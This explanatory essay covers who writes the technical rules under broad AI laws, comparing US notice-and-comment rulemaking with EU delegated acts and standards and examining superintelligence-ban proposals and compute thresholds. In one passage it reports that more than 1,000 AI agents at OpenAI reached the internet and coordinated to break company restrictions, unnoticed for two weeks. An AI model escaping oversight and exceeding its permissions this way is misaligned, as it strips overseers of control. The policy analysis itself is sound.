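# Who writes the technical rules after a broad AI law is passed

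## How a broad statute becomes a technical rule

In delegated rulemaking, a legislature passes a law and another body writes the detailed rules that make it work. For example, a law may forbid the sale of unsafe food, and that body must then decide how much lead makes food unsafe. Legislatures have long delegated rulemaking in technical fields, and they are now doing so for artificial intelligence.

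People disagree about who should write the details of an AI law. Some campaigners for strict limits want a broad mandate, meaning a law that states a goal or a prohibition and leaves its technical content for later. Others would put the definitions and numbers in the statute, and still others would leave them to standards bodies or private auditors. Unless the legislature writes all the details, a delegate (an agency, a standards body or an auditor) writes the rest. What the delegate may do and who can overrule it depend on procedure, and American and European procedures differ a good deal.

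### The American path

An American agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so a technical rule begins with a grant of authority in a statute. Some grants are a sentence long and cover everything the agency does. *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates*, a Foundation for American Innovation proposal for clearer drafting, offers a narrower model clause that begins "The Secretary shall issue regulations establishing" and leaves a blank for what the regulations must establish. The word "shall" requires the agency to act, where "may" would only allow it to.

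According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, Congress delegates rulemaking authority to agencies mainly because they have technical expertise, and it can still amend that authority or repeal the rules. Until it does, a valid rule binds citizens and courts as a statute does.

Agencies turn the grant into such a rule through rulemaking, usually by notice and comment under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, and answers the significant ones. Work starts well before the draft appears. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes agencies gathering information through informal conversations, publishing an advance notice to ask for ideas, or inviting interested groups to negotiate the text among themselves.

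The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the President's budget office, then reviews every "significant" draft rule before the public sees it. OIRA's acting head set out the tests in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025). A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, interfere with another agency's work, alter certain federal spending programs, or raise novel legal or policy issues. A rule that could halt the training of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) would almost certainly qualify. Agencies should expect the review to take up to 90 days and may not publish the rule until it ends. OIRA can send a draft back because the analysis is weak or because the draft conflicts with the President's priorities. It also reviews significant guidance documents,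 so an agency can't avoid review by issuing its rule as guidance.

Independent commissions, such as the Federal Trade Commission, were outside this review until an executive order of February 2025 brought them in (Federal Register, 2025). The same order makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General controlling for all executive branch employees, including when they write regulations. A bill that delegates rulemaking to an expert agency therefore also delegates it to whichever White House is in office when the rule is written. President Trump has also added a "ten-for-one rule", which requires an agency to find ten existing regulations to remove for each new one it wants.

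After OIRA finishes its review, the agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone may comment, usually for 30 to 60 days, though complex rules can get 180 or more. According to the Office of the Federal Register, an agency may not decide by counting comments for and against. It must base its decision on the record, which is the data, expert opinion and argument gathered by then. If the comments raise serious problems, the agency can drop the rule or publish a new proposal. It can go ahead if the changes are minor or follow logically from what it first proposed.

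The final text goes back to OIRA for a second review. The agency then publishes it with an explanation of the rule's basis and purpose and replies to the comments. Major rules, roughly those with large economic effects, cannot take effect for 60 days. During that time, Congress can pass a resolution voiding the rule, but the resolution needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Two full OIRA reviews, a 60-day comment period and the final 60-day wait add up to 300 days, not counting the time the agency spends drafting the rule and reading the comments.

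Courts can then review the rule. Under section 706 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, judges must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or contrary to law or the Constitution. They can also order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. Since 2024 they have decided what an unclear statute means without deferring to the agency's reading. A court that throws out a rule usually returns it to the agency, which may have to start again from a new proposal.

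Agencies can sometimes skip notice and comment. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. It also lets an agency skip the procedure for "good cause", for instance when waiting would be impracticable. The Office of the Federal Register gives another case, in which Congress has already dictated the outcome and left the agency no discretion. An AI ban that Congress framed as a defense measure, or wrote in full detail, might therefore move faster and with less warning to outsiders.

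### The European path

The European Union's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without a national law to carry it out. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Act as combining outright prohibitions with conformity assessment, in which a provider checks a product against legal requirements before selling it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, negotiated the text from a Commission proposal of April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Different bodies write much of the detail afterwards, in several separate instruments.

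A delegated act is the strongest of these. The Commission writes it, and it can supplement or amend parts of the law. The EU treaties allow this only for "non-essential elements", and the law has to fix the aims, scope and duration of the power. Parliament or the Council can veto the result. Under the AI Act they have three months to do so, and either can extend that by three more. For example, the Commission can use a delegated act to change the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

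An implementing act only sets uniform conditions for applying the law. A committee of national officials votes on the Commission's draft and can block it. The Commission can use an implementing act to establish common technical specifications when suitable standards are missing.

Guidelines are the Commission's published view of what the law means. They don't bind companies or courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the law is interpreted. National regulators and corporate lawyers still pay attention to them, and the lawyers don't want to be the first to test a different reading.

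A harmonised standard comes from outside government. The Commission asks a European standards organization to write a technical standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. The company can instead prove compliance another way, but this usually costs more and carries more risk. In a 2016 case about building materials, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though its use is voluntary.

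A voluntary code of practice also covers general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues describe it as detailed guidance on how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Providers who sign it can use it as evidence of compliance while no harmonised standard exists.

The treaty limit on delegated acts has no close American equivalent, and it could be used to challenge a short ban. If the EU prohibited superintelligence and left the Commission to define the word, an opponent could argue that the definition is the essential element of the law, so only Parliament and the Council may write it.

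### Which instruments bind

| Instrument | Author | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative rule (US) | Agency, after White House review | Binds like a statute |
| Interpretive rule (US) | Agency | May not add new requirements; lawyers disagree on whether it binds at all |
| Policy statement (US) | Agency | Does not bind |
| Delegated act (EU) | Commission, subject to veto | Binds |
| Implementing act (EU) | Commission, with a committee of national officials | Binds |
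| Guidelines (EU) | Commission | Do not bind |
| Harmonised standard (EU) | Standards organization | Voluntary; gives a presumption of compliance |
| Code of practice (EU) | Independent experts, with companies and others taking part | Voluntary; helps to show compliance |

The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* reports wide agreement that policy statements aren't legally binding, but much less agreement about whether interpretive rules are.

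For a technical law, voluntary instruments can matter more than the last column suggests. The binding text may require only "appropriate" accuracy or testing, with the first specific number appearing in the standard.

### How common open-ended grants are

Broad grants of power are common in American law. *Navigating the Web of Agency Authority with AI*, a post by McLaughlin and Scacchi on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, counts more than 56,000 delegations behind federal regulations. It classes 37% of them as general, meaning broad or vague, and the rest as specific directions to do a particular thing.

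The number is less reliable than it looks. The two researchers explain their method in a working paper, *Introduction to the Nondelegation Project (Beta), Version 1.0* (2025). They took each part of the Code of Federal Regulations (a part covers roughly one subject), listed the sections of statute that the agency cites as its authority, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort each section as general or specific. The number therefore appears to count citations, so one section can be counted many times. The most cited specific grant, section 42 of the tax code, has 11,110 citations. If the total includes all of them, that section accounts for about a fifth of it.

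The researchers also counted a statute as general if it mixed general and specific language, which pushes the share up. The main income tax regulations are missing from the database. The sorting model scored 94% on a test of 18 statutes, or about one mistake, and a test that small can't rule out a much higher error rate. The publisher, the Pacific Legal Foundation, is a law firm that campaigns against broad delegation. *A database to track the administrative state like never before* (Scacchi and McLaughlin, 2025) presents the database as a source of targets for regulatory reform.

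A more basic problem is that a general grant can accompany very detailed law. The most cited one, with 3,775 citations, lets the Treasury write whatever rules it needs to enforce the tax code, which is itself highly detailed. So the 37% doesn't measure how often Congress states a goal and leaves the substance open.

Bull (2025), in *The Once and Future Legislature*, addresses that question more directly, for the same foundation. Bull graded the statutory provisions behind the major rules that agencies issued in 2014 and 2018. Only 4.7% set a numerical goal. Another 47.4% set a qualitative goal, such as preventing "unreasonable risks", and 47.9% gave the agency almost complete discretion. On how strict the rules could be, the share giving almost complete discretion rose to 63.7%. The sample is narrow, covering only major rules from two years, but Bull did read the provisions with this question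 in mind.

*Mapping Agency Authority in Environmental Law Post-Loper Bright*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, catalogs more than 1,500 provisions that give agencies discretion in nine major environmental statutes. A broad AI mandate would therefore have ample precedent, but a superintelligence ban would be unusual in how much it depended on a single undefined word.

### What a one-sentence ban leaves open

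Campaigners for a simple prohibition favor a rule that says roughly "no one may develop superintelligence", which is also the idea behind the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States. Its supporters' aim is clear, but an inspector who arrived at a data center with only that sentence would not know what to look for. Before anyone can enforce the rule, somebody has to decide at least the following.

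1. Definition. Superintelligence might mean a system that beats the best human experts at nearly every mental task, or one that beats all of humanity working together. Chess programs have beaten every human for years, so the definition also needs some idea of breadth. "Develop" is no easier: it could cover a training run, a later modification, or publishing a method that others could use.
2. Measure. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. A rule that is to stop development in advance needs something observable beforehand, such as the computation a developer plans to use. A rule that relies on test scores acts later, when the thing may already be sitting on a server.
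3. Threshold. Whatever the measure, there has to be a point on it where the lawful becomes unlawful.
4. Tester. The developer could run the tests, or a private auditor, or a public body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The choice decides who gets access to the model and whose results count when they disagree.
5. Standard of proof. Suppose the evidence puts the chance that a planned system would cross the line at 30%. If the government must show that crossing is more likely than not, the project goes ahead. If the developer must show that the chance is below 5%, it stops. The facts are the same in both cases.
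6. Exemptions. Military projects, safety research and systems confined to one field such as protein design will all have advocates.
7. Start date. The law may or may not reach models that already exist and training runs already under way. It also needs a default, meaning what it permits or forbids while the detailed rules do not yet exist.
8. Penalty. A fixed fine of $1 million is a rounding error for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The EU's AI Act sets its top fine for prohibited practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A legislature could also reach for prison terms or an order to delete the model, and it has to say whether a developer who crossed the line by accident is guilty.

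Some of these look like engineering and some like politics, but the boundary between the two shifts. The threshold is a number, but it also determines which companies the law covers. Bull's scheme includes a test of coverage, which is whether a statute marks off what it regulates. The one-sentence ban would rate medium at best on this test, because the word "superintelligence" excludes plenty of software but doesn't specify anything to measure.

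### One decision in numbers

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while building a model. Lawmakers like it as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The standard estimate is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the chunks of text it learns from, each a bit shorter than a word on average. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters.

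A model with 1 trillion parameters (10^12) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13) therefore needs

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations.

Suppose a rule covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and a model's first training run uses 10% less than that. Developers usually then train the model further on worked examples and on tasks with automatic scoring, which may do much to make it useful. If this later training adds 20% to the compute, the total is 1.08 × 10^26 operations. The model is then covered if later training counts toward the threshold, but not if only the first run counts, even though its abilities are the same in both cases. California's 2025 frontier AI law, which uses the 10^26 figure, specifies in the statute that later training counts.

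The formula also requires a choice about which parameters to count. Many large models send each token through only some of their parameters. If this one used a tenth of them at a time, an accurate estimate for the first run would fall from nine times the EU's threshold of 10^25 to 9 × 10^24, which is below it. A rule that refers to "parameters" without specifying which ones leaves a factor of ten open to dispute. Better training methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a threshold that fits this year's models will gradually correspond to more capable ones.

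Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Drift occurs when a rule moves away from what the law's supporters meant, whether officials, experts or later politicians cause it. If a developer persuades the agency to leave out the extra 20%, and the public is less safe as a result, that is capture. If a new administration raises the threshold to 10^27 because it wants domestic companies to build faster, that is drift, even if no company asked for it.

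## The case for a broad mandate with the details left to regulators

Supporters of a broad mandate want the legislature to settle one political question, whether anyone may build superintelligence, and then leave the technical questions to specialists. They have mostly made this case in short public statements, but one bill in Congress now sets out this approach in statutory language and in much more detail.

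### The public calls

The best-known of these texts is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released in October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who signed it, reprints it in full in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The text specifies no regulator, threshold or test, and no way to tell when scientists have reached a consensus.

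A month earlier, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and two partner organizations had released the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. Its more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI systems must never do or that people must never use them for. The organizers offer examples, such as a ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization, but they don't endorse any particular red line. They write that the exact definitions "will have to be the result of scientific-diplomatic dialogues". They expect enforcement to combine a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an inspection body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

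The organizers object that AI companies now set their own limits. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to define the level of risk they would treat as intolerable, but in the organizers' view, nothing prevents a company from setting that level too high or never setting it.

American campaigners made the same complaint in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Twenty organizations signed, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They ask Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" for advanced AI. They also want compulsory independent audits and the freedom for states to go further than Congress. They don't ask for a ban, or specify which agency would write the standards or what "advanced"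 means.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced this bill on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The sponsors were responding to incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. In one, more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. In the announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), Casar said, "Congress should immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control."

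The definition changed in the three weeks between those dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary for the announcement, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human thinking in many fields or kinds of work, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced text is narrower. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system must now beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A system exactly as good as people therefore no longer counts as superintelligent. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities.

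The ban also covers weaker systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article, quotes a clause on "precursor" characteristics, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including a system's capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

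Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would impose a temporary pause on advanced AI, which Stan says it defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The EU uses the same threshold. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced systems. They would have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing anything to the public. The department, advised by a board of experts, would also monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

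Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

Under the bill, Congress would set the threshold for the pause and list the forbidden traits, and the department would write the development rules and the review process. The default is strict because advanced development would stop until the rules exist.

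Sanders had used a different method in March 2026, in a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the construction of AI data centers. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the Statement on Superintelligence in its findings, so the campaigners' wording had reached a bill within six months. But only Congress could have ended the construction moratorium, because the text in Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* keeps it in force until new legislation "expressly terminates the moratorium". The September bill in effect gives that decision to the department.

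### Legislators lack the expertise

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress delegates mainly to draw on regulators' expertise, and this argument seems especially strong for AI. Sanders called it "fairly insane" that the industry doesn't know where the technology may go next. If the people who build these systems can't predict how they will develop, a congressional committee is unlikely to write a definition that lasts.

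Supporters can add that a person may know enough to forbid something without knowing enough to define it precisely. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, pointed out that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein could see that nuclear fission was dangerous but couldn't have proposed detailed rules for controlling centrifuges.

The first precursor trait is a good example. In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The sponsors had introduced the bill in September, before this evidence existed, so senators couldn't have used it to decide whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating AI research. A department could study that question and revisit it as new measurements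 came in.

Reason draws the opposite lesson from the same clause. The word "greatly" does not modify "automate", and the sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Read literally, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already run. A department might prevent that result by defining "automate" to mean research with no human involvement, but a laboratory could then avoid the ban by keeping one employee to approve whatever the AI proposed. A commenter raised the same difficulty with the Red Lines organizers, noting that a human who only rubber-stamps decisions might hardly slow the work. Choosing the definition takes technical knowledge, but the choice also determines whether the ban has any effect.

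The other difficulty is that much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. A new department may be able to recruit from them. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But a handful of endorsements is weak evidence that the department could fill its posts.

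### Numbers in a statute go out of date

Congress can change a number in a statute only by passing another law. Suppose that better training methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year. After three years, a developer could use just under 10^25 operations to train a model as capable as one that once took nearly 8 × 10^25, and a threshold of 10^25 wouldn't cover the new model.

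The same thing can happen in the other direction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model. If a legislature had made that pause permanent, the law would now forbid models that many people use every day, and supporters of a narrow ban on superintelligence would have to defend it anyway.

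An agency can update a number more easily, though the waiting periods in American rulemaking can take 300 days. On the same assumption about training methods, a new threshold would be out of date by a factor of about 1.8 when it took effect, unless the agency allowed for this in advance. That is still much better than waiting for Congress. This argument supports delegating the numbers, but it has little bearing on who should define superintelligence. Even the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, who want a regulator to write the rules, put 10^25 in the bill because they needed a threshold that would work on the first day, before the department had any staff.

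### A short demand holds a coalition together

The Statement's signatories include Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists an evangelical leader and five Nobel laureates. These people would be unlikely to agree on a licensing scheme. Mowshowitz notes that even he and the researcher Nate Soares, who are both in the AI safety movement, would each have written a different statement, but both signed to avoid fighting over small differences.

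The Red Lines organizers chose their wording for the same reason. When a reader asked why the text didn't mention human extinction, they replied that the word would have kept most heads of state and organizations from signing. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control," which they consider an earlier step in most of the worst scenarios.

In September 2026, the Alliance for Secure AI signed the letter asking for binding government standards. A week later, when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the Alliance's chief executive praised them for taking the problem seriously but called for "a more measured approach" and didn't endorse the ban. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, took a similar position in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He supports a federal AI agency and is open to a pause of several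 years, but opposes a permanent American ban as too broad. Two cases don't prove much, but they fit the campaigners' worry that each added detail gives some ally a reason to leave.

Casar seems to have drawn that conclusion too. In November Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Casar then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on this subject alone might win Republican support. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. According to Reason, the term "recursive self-improvement" appears in that bill once and is not defined.

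The weakness of this argument is that the signers still disagree after signing. The Future of Life Institute released a poll with its Statement, and supporters cite its finding that 64% of American adults agree with them. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the institute, reports that this figure combines the 30% who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with the 34% who would allow it once someone has confirmed that it is safe and controllable. Both groups can support a prohibition today, but they would want opposite decisions from a regulator who had good evidence of safety. A broad mandate postpones that dispute until the rulemaking, when far fewer people are paying attention.

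### Developers should have to prove safety

If developers must show that a system is safe before they build it, the legislature doesn't have to list every dangerous ability or choose the tests. The company proposes the tests, collects the evidence and makes its case. The regulator accepts or rejects that case, and the company can't build the system if nobody knows how to prove that it is safe.

Marcus recommends that Sanders and Casar adopt wording proposed by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. It would allow narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. Developers could build more capable and autonomous systems only if they "can demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they have enough control over those systems. Marcus prefers this to a permanent ban because it gives companies a standard to meet, and so a reason to do the safety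 research.

Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, compares this with drug approval. A pharmaceutical company has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new medicine, and nobody expects Congress to design the trials. Sanders has also used the language of drug law. PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction* quotes him asking for safeguards that make AI "safe and effective" and for government approval before release.

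The drug statute itself settled a lot, however. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962 Congress also required them to prove effectiveness through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Companies now had to wait for FDA approval before selling a drug, whereas under the 1938 law they could generally start if the FDA didn't object in time. The FDA filled in the details with regulations that explain what makes a study well controlled, for instance how to choose a comparison group and limit bias, and that divide human trials into three phases.

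Congress also made it fairly easy to tell who had to apply. The statute defines a drug largely by its intended use, so a company that sells a pill as a treatment for disease falls under the law. Intended use wouldn't work as a test for superintelligence, because a developer can intend to build an office assistant and end up with something much more capable. Aguirre's wording doesn't solve this problem either. The burden of proof moves much of the testing onto developers, but a regulator would still have to decide which systems are far enough below the frontier to need no proof.

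An AI regulator would also have to act earlier than the FDA does. The FDA controls sales, and a company can usually make a compound and test it on animals before it needs the agency's permission to try it on people. The campaigners want to stop superintelligence before anyone creates it, so the regulator would have to judge safety from a plan and from experiments on weaker systems. Mowshowitz, who supports the Statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, which someone would have to choose.

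### Slogans and the statutes behind them

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objected to the Statement that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He expects that enforcing the policy would take a global body with dangerous amounts of power. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that people can establish that they share a goal before looking for a plan. Tegmark gave the example of child labor, saying campaigners were right to demand a ban without first defining "child" or "labor". Ball replied that restrictions on child labor are far easier to put into practice.

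American child labor law partly supports each of them. The campaign did come before the definitions. But when Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act in 1938, it wrote the basic minimum age of 16 into the statute and left officials to decide which jobs were too hazardous for 16- and 17-year-olds. Congress could delegate that harder part because the central term, age, was a number that an inspector could check against a birth certificate.

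A commenter on LessWrong offered a more recent example in reply to a lawyer who had criticized campaigners for demanding an AI ban defined by its outcome. People commonly called the American gun law of 1994 the "assault weapons ban", but the statute named particular models, listed the features that made other guns illegal, and banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds. On this view, critics of a short demand are confusing a slogan with a draft law, since nobody expected people calling for the gun ban to list those features themselves.

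That is a fair defense of the slogan, but it is weak support for a broad mandate, because Congress wrote the details of the 1994 gun ban itself. The lawyer replied that the ban's supporters presumably had specifics ready when a legislator asked for them. Sanders and Casar have largely followed the same pattern, with a short title and a list of forbidden traits in the text.

The gun law also shows how such lists can fail. A semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine was illegal if it had at least two of five features, among them a bayonet mount and a folding stock. Another commenter in the discussion complained that much of this was about appearance, and that some ordinary hunting rifles were more powerful than the guns on the list. Manufacturers could remove a feature and keep selling nearly the same weapon. A regulator with authority to revise the list might have closed that gap, or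 widened it if they disliked the law.

### What the delegate has to be like

A broad mandate works as its supporters hope only if the regulator can judge a company's evidence without depending on the company to explain it. Regulators have a mixed record of avoiding this kind of capture, which needs separate treatment. Courts must also accept the regulator's reading of the law, and American judges no longer defer to that reading and tend to interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor. A vague ban with a 20-year prison term could therefore turn out narrower than legislators intended.

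The regulator must also be willing to refuse permission for years while companies, investors and perhaps the military press for approval. The strict default in the Sanders and Casar bill helps because leaving the department unstaffed would prolong the pause, but it doesn't protect against a department that opens promptly and writes weak rules. The President would choose the head of a cabinet department and could overrule its lawyers on what the law means. The day before the sponsors introduced their bill, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. A secretary who agreed with him could hire the staff, publish a few permissive rules and end the pause without asking Congress.

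## The case for writing the details into the statute

People who want detailed statutes worry that if a cabinet secretary can end a pause by publishing a few weak rules, Congress has not really decided whether to have one. They see the details as the policy itself. A ban on training runs above 10^25 operations and a ban on runs above 10^28 could have the same title and preamble, but they would stop very different numbers of companies. A call for "a ban" is therefore not definite until it specifies the threshold.

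### Bans defined by their result

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, objects to proposals that define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as whatever AI companies build that could lead to human extinction, in the LessWrong post *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025). Such a rule forbids a result, so nobody can be sure that a system breaks it until the result has happened, and after an extinction there would be no court to hear the case. Hernandez concludes that a ban must instead cover precursors that an inspector can find earlier. Hernandez's illustrative examples are the abilities to replicate without help, acquire resources on a large scale, and deceive systematically. Hernandez also argues for strict liability, so that a developer who crosses the line is liable without proof of intent or carelessness.

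The argument treats "could lead to" as "leads to" a little too quickly. A law against conduct that could cause a disaster can apply before one happens, just as courts convict people of reckless driving when nobody has crashed. But judges can recognize reckless driving because there have been millions of crashes. They have no such experience with superintelligence, so the legislature would need to specify what counts as evidence of the danger.

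Some of Hernandez's legal parallels are closer than others. Under European data protection law, regulators can fine a company for weak security even if nobody has stolen anything, which is close to what a precursor ban would do. European product liability law doesn't require proof of carelessness, but it compensates people only after a defective product has hurt them.

The main parallel is nuclear arms control. Hernandez points out that its rules rely on measurable quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, rather than forbidding "whatever weapons might end humanity". The figures are real, but they aren't in the main treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids most countries to make "nuclear weapons" without defining the term. The plutonium and uranium figures come from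 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses them to plan its inspections, and the missile figures come from a voluntary agreement among exporting countries. This looks a lot like a broad mandate whose details came later. It could work because governments in 1968 already knew what a nuclear weapon was, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about superintelligence.

TsviBT (2024), in *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, wondered whether a fuzzy definition is a problem, given how many the law already uses. Hernandez answers that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, and that prison terms keep people well away from the line in ordinary criminal law, whereas companies can budget for fines. Hernandez expects an AGI ban to copy the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, which cover selling, deploying or using certain systems, such as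 those that score people on their social behavior, but not building them internally.

The Statement on Superintelligence mostly avoids this objection because it defines superintelligence by ability, not harm. A weaker version still applies, since a ban on creating such a system needs a proxy for abilities that nobody can test yet. Hernandez predicts that politicians without help will choose computation because it is the easiest to measure. Companies would then design systems to stay just under the limit, much as multinationals arrange their affairs to stop just short of tax evasion.

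That prediction also counts against Hernandez's own remedy, because a company's lawyers can use any precise line to work out what is still allowed. A commenter on LessWrong suggested a long list of forbidden activities, plus a final clause forbidding any new route to superintelligence that the list had missed. Hernandez replied that company lawyers would look for ways around whatever words the government signed. The final clause would also bring back the vagueness that the list was meant to remove.

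### Ball's objection to a superintelligence ban

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes a ban altogether. He argues that the slogan has no workable policy behind it. A reader of his newsletter compared the proposal to "defund the police" and "build the wall", but added that attacking a slogan on its policy merits is itself a political move.

Ball gave his reasons in a November 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, which the podcaster Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He called the idea of a ban "quite nebulous". A ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and he expects any plausible definition to cover systems that people would want. He gave the example of an AI that solves the outstanding problems in mathematics, speeds up science, and writes code and legal arguments better than anyone alive. Many definitions of superintelligence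 would cover it, but he saw nothing inherently dangerous in it. *Reason* magazine has since raised the same problem with the precursor traits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

Ball also objected to the condition for lifting the ban. He argued that researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, so some group would need an exemption and would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. According to Mowshowitz, Ball had said that the "until proven safe" part worried him, and that he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply opposed superintelligence forever. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, was surprised, because he assumed its drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball.

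Tegmark replied that under his drug-approval model, the law doesn't have to define superintelligence, only the harms that companies must rule out in advance, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. This also largely answers Hernandez, because a rule defined by an outcome can work before the outcome occurs if the developer needs permission first.

Ball answered that regulators don't usually ask anyone to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration requires many positive statements about a plane's parts, for example that a turbine blade has a certain chemistry and meets a technical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Nobody has a comparable set of statements for an AI that can do almost anything. He also expected the list of harms to grow until it included job losses, and established businesses could then use the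 regulator to block competitors.

Tegmark's best example was nuclear power, where he said the law requires a company to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor. But that number isn't in the statute. The Atomic Energy Act calls for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later adopted the one-in-10,000 figure as a benchmark. So the example supports delegation more than it supports a simple law. Tegmark's proposal also still needs a definition, because it would apply to systems that "plausible experts" think could cause harm, and somebody has to choose the experts.

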